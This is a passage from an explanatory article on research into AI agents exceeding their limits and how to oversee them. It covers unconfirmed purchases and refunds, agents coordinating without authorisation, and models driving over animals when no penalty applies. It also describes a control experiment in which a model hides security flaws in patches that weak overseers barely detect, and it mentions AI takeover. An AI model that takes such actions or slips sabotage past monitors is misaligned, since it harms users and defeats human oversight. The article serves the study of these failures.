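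Training on correct examples removed these violations in the office. The researchers then gave the model 17 unfamiliar tools for an online shop. The untrained model made seven purchases, cancellations or refunds without confirmation in 547 tasks, and the trained one made 24. The trained model also completed more tasks, 83 per cent compared with 74. Kovalenko and Redchych think it had learned to ask before using particular tools, rather than before any irreversible action. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions and varying the tools' names during training reduced the number of unconfirmed actions from 24 to 19, but the difference was not statistically significant.

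When two contacts had the same first name, neither the untrained model nor any trained version learned to ask which one the user meant. They guessed, and one trained version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 meeting-scheduling tasks. Zhang and colleagues' robot, by contrast, asked about anything that could change its plan.

Companies sell much larger models than this one as agents, but Kovalenko and Redchych cite evidence that leading agents make one of the same mistakes. When the result of an action was still pending, or the same request had arrived twice, these agents repeated the action in 56 to 74 per cent of cases. Repeating an order or a payment could charge the customer twice.

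### Two units of fuel to spare a pig

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that are told exactly what they are about to harm. A language model directs two tractors that collect corn. When something blocks the route, the autopilot stops, names the obstacle and prompts the model for a decision. Driving over an animal carries no penalty, while going around it usually takes two units of fuel, which the tractors have plenty of. Driving over a rock takes ten. All nine models avoided at least 99 per cent of the rocks, so they understood the choices.

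Each model worked 30 shifts with each of two briefings. The neutral briefing told the model that its crew would be scored on crops and teamwork. The other added morality as a third criterion, without defining it or mentioning animals. The table shows how often eight of the models drove over an animal in their way. The ninth, Claude Sonnet 5, did so 18 per cent of the time with the morality briefing and had no comparable result with the neutral briefing.

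| Model | Morality briefing | Neutral briefing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models knew the same things about animals under both briefings. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned under the morality briefing that a pig is a living creature and worth two units of fuel, but under the neutral one it called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". DeepSeek V3.1 wondered whether it should avoid animals, noted that the briefing mentioned no penalty, and drove over the pig. In terms of u − μR, the models could recognise the harm but gave it almost no weight without the extra criterion.

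The effect of the morality briefing was also fragile. When the researchers removed its four lines about how the tractor works, the share of animals driven over fell from 39 to about 4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 18 to about 3 per cent for Sonnet 5. Filler text of the same length had no such effect. Turning off Haiku's step-by-step reasoning raised its rate from 4.5 to 94 per cent. Sonnet 5 drove over 17 per cent of the animals when going around them used one unit of fuel and 39 per cent when it used eight. When the researchers told Sonnet 5 and Haiku that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, both rates fell below 1 per cent.

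This is still a game, and its prompts describe anything except a rock as "flattened for free", which a model could take as permission. People also disagree more about the moral importance of animals than about vases. But half of the animals were farm animals such as cows and pigs, and few farmers would give up a cow to save a little fuel. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, so they may have been partly protecting property.

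Agents have also exceeded their limits outside published benchmarks. Choudhury and colleagues mention a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated without authorisation.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Nobody can read off how much weight a language model gives to a written instruction, and in HarvestBench four lines about a tractor changed it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* restores an explicit penalty. The agent proposes several actions, gives each a score u, and always includes a cautious default, such as doing nothing or handing over to a person. A group of overseers, which can be weaker language models, then scores every proposal. If q_i(a) is overseer i's score for action a, and ∅ is the default, the penalty is

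R = Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(∅)|

and the agent takes the action with the highest u − μR. This has the form of AUP, but the scores can be any numbers, so nobody has to calculate how well the agent could pursue other goals. The penalty therefore measures how different an action looks to the overseers. Like AUP, it counts differences in both directions, so an action that the overseers consider much safer than the default also gets a penalty.

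After each action, the system learns how much harm the action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and changes the weight:

new μ = μ + η(harm − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a fully harmful action raises the weight μ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful action. Because the weight keeps falling while the agent does no harm, an agent that would do more harm without a penalty tends to end up doing harm about once in 20 actions.

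The paper proves that after n actions the average harm is at most

α + ((μ_safe − μ₀)/η + 1) / n

where μ₀ is the starting weight and μ_safe is a weight at which the agent would always choose the default. Suppose μ₀ is 0, μ_safe is 3 and η is 0.3. The second term is then 11/n, which is 0.11 after 100 actions and 0.011 after 1,000. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen.

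Armstrong and Levinstein worried that designers who gradually lowered μ might skip the safe range. With this method, designers don't need to know where that range is, because the method raises μ again after a mistake. That works for mistakes people can survive, but Armstrong and Levinstein's example was an AI taking over the world, after which nobody could adjust anything. According to the paper, the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The proof also assumes that the default is harmless, which would be false if the default were letting go of the wheel on a winding road. For each other action, at least one overseer must give a score different from the default's. Otherwise the penalty is zero, and no weight can rule the action out.

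In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems: thorough, medium and minimal, with the minimal patch as the default. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten overseers, all running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch. Each overseer saw only four other files, chosen at random. The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, shows what an operator could expect from choosing at random between the thorough and minimal patches, in proportions that give the same rate of flaws.

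| Tolerated rate of flaws | Actual rate | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal patches only | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates stayed close to or below the tolerated ones, as the theory predicts. But the method solved at most about four more of the 300 problems than random choice would have, which suggests that the overseers could barely tell a sabotaged patch from an honest one. Adjusting μ kept the harm down mainly by making the agent choose less thorough patches.

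The method did better in a text adventure game with labelled ethical violations. Each of five overseers watched for one kind of problem, such as dishonesty or harm to others. With a tolerated rate of 15 per cent, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent, and the agent earned about as much reward as it did without oversight. The designers had told these overseers which human values to look out for, whereas the code reviewers had to flag anything suspicious without knowing what kinds of flaw to expect.

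### Cleaning up afterwards

Some damage will happen despite these measures, and a good agent would then try to repair it. This is the kind of offsetting people want, like closing the front door before the wind knocks over the vase. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that posts a file of sensitive employee data in a company's public channel instead of a private one. The agent then deletes the message, checks who still has access, posts the file in the right place and tells the people concerned what happened.

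The researchers collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of recovery plans from 230 people. People generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones, but they often disagreed about which plan was better. Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Armstrong expected people with very different values to agree on what counts as low impact. They may well agree that the leak was harmful, but these results suggest they would often disagree about how best to fix it.

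Li and colleagues then trained a small model on these judgements and used it to pick the best of ten plans proposed by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the combination on 50 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. From human comparisons of the results, they estimate that people would prefer its recoveries to the unaided agent's 67 per cent of the time.

The method assumes that something else has already detected the harm. An agent like Bob, who doesn't know that the absent team's service has failed, would not start a repair. Some harm also can't be repaired. For example, deleting the message can't help once a colleague has read the file.
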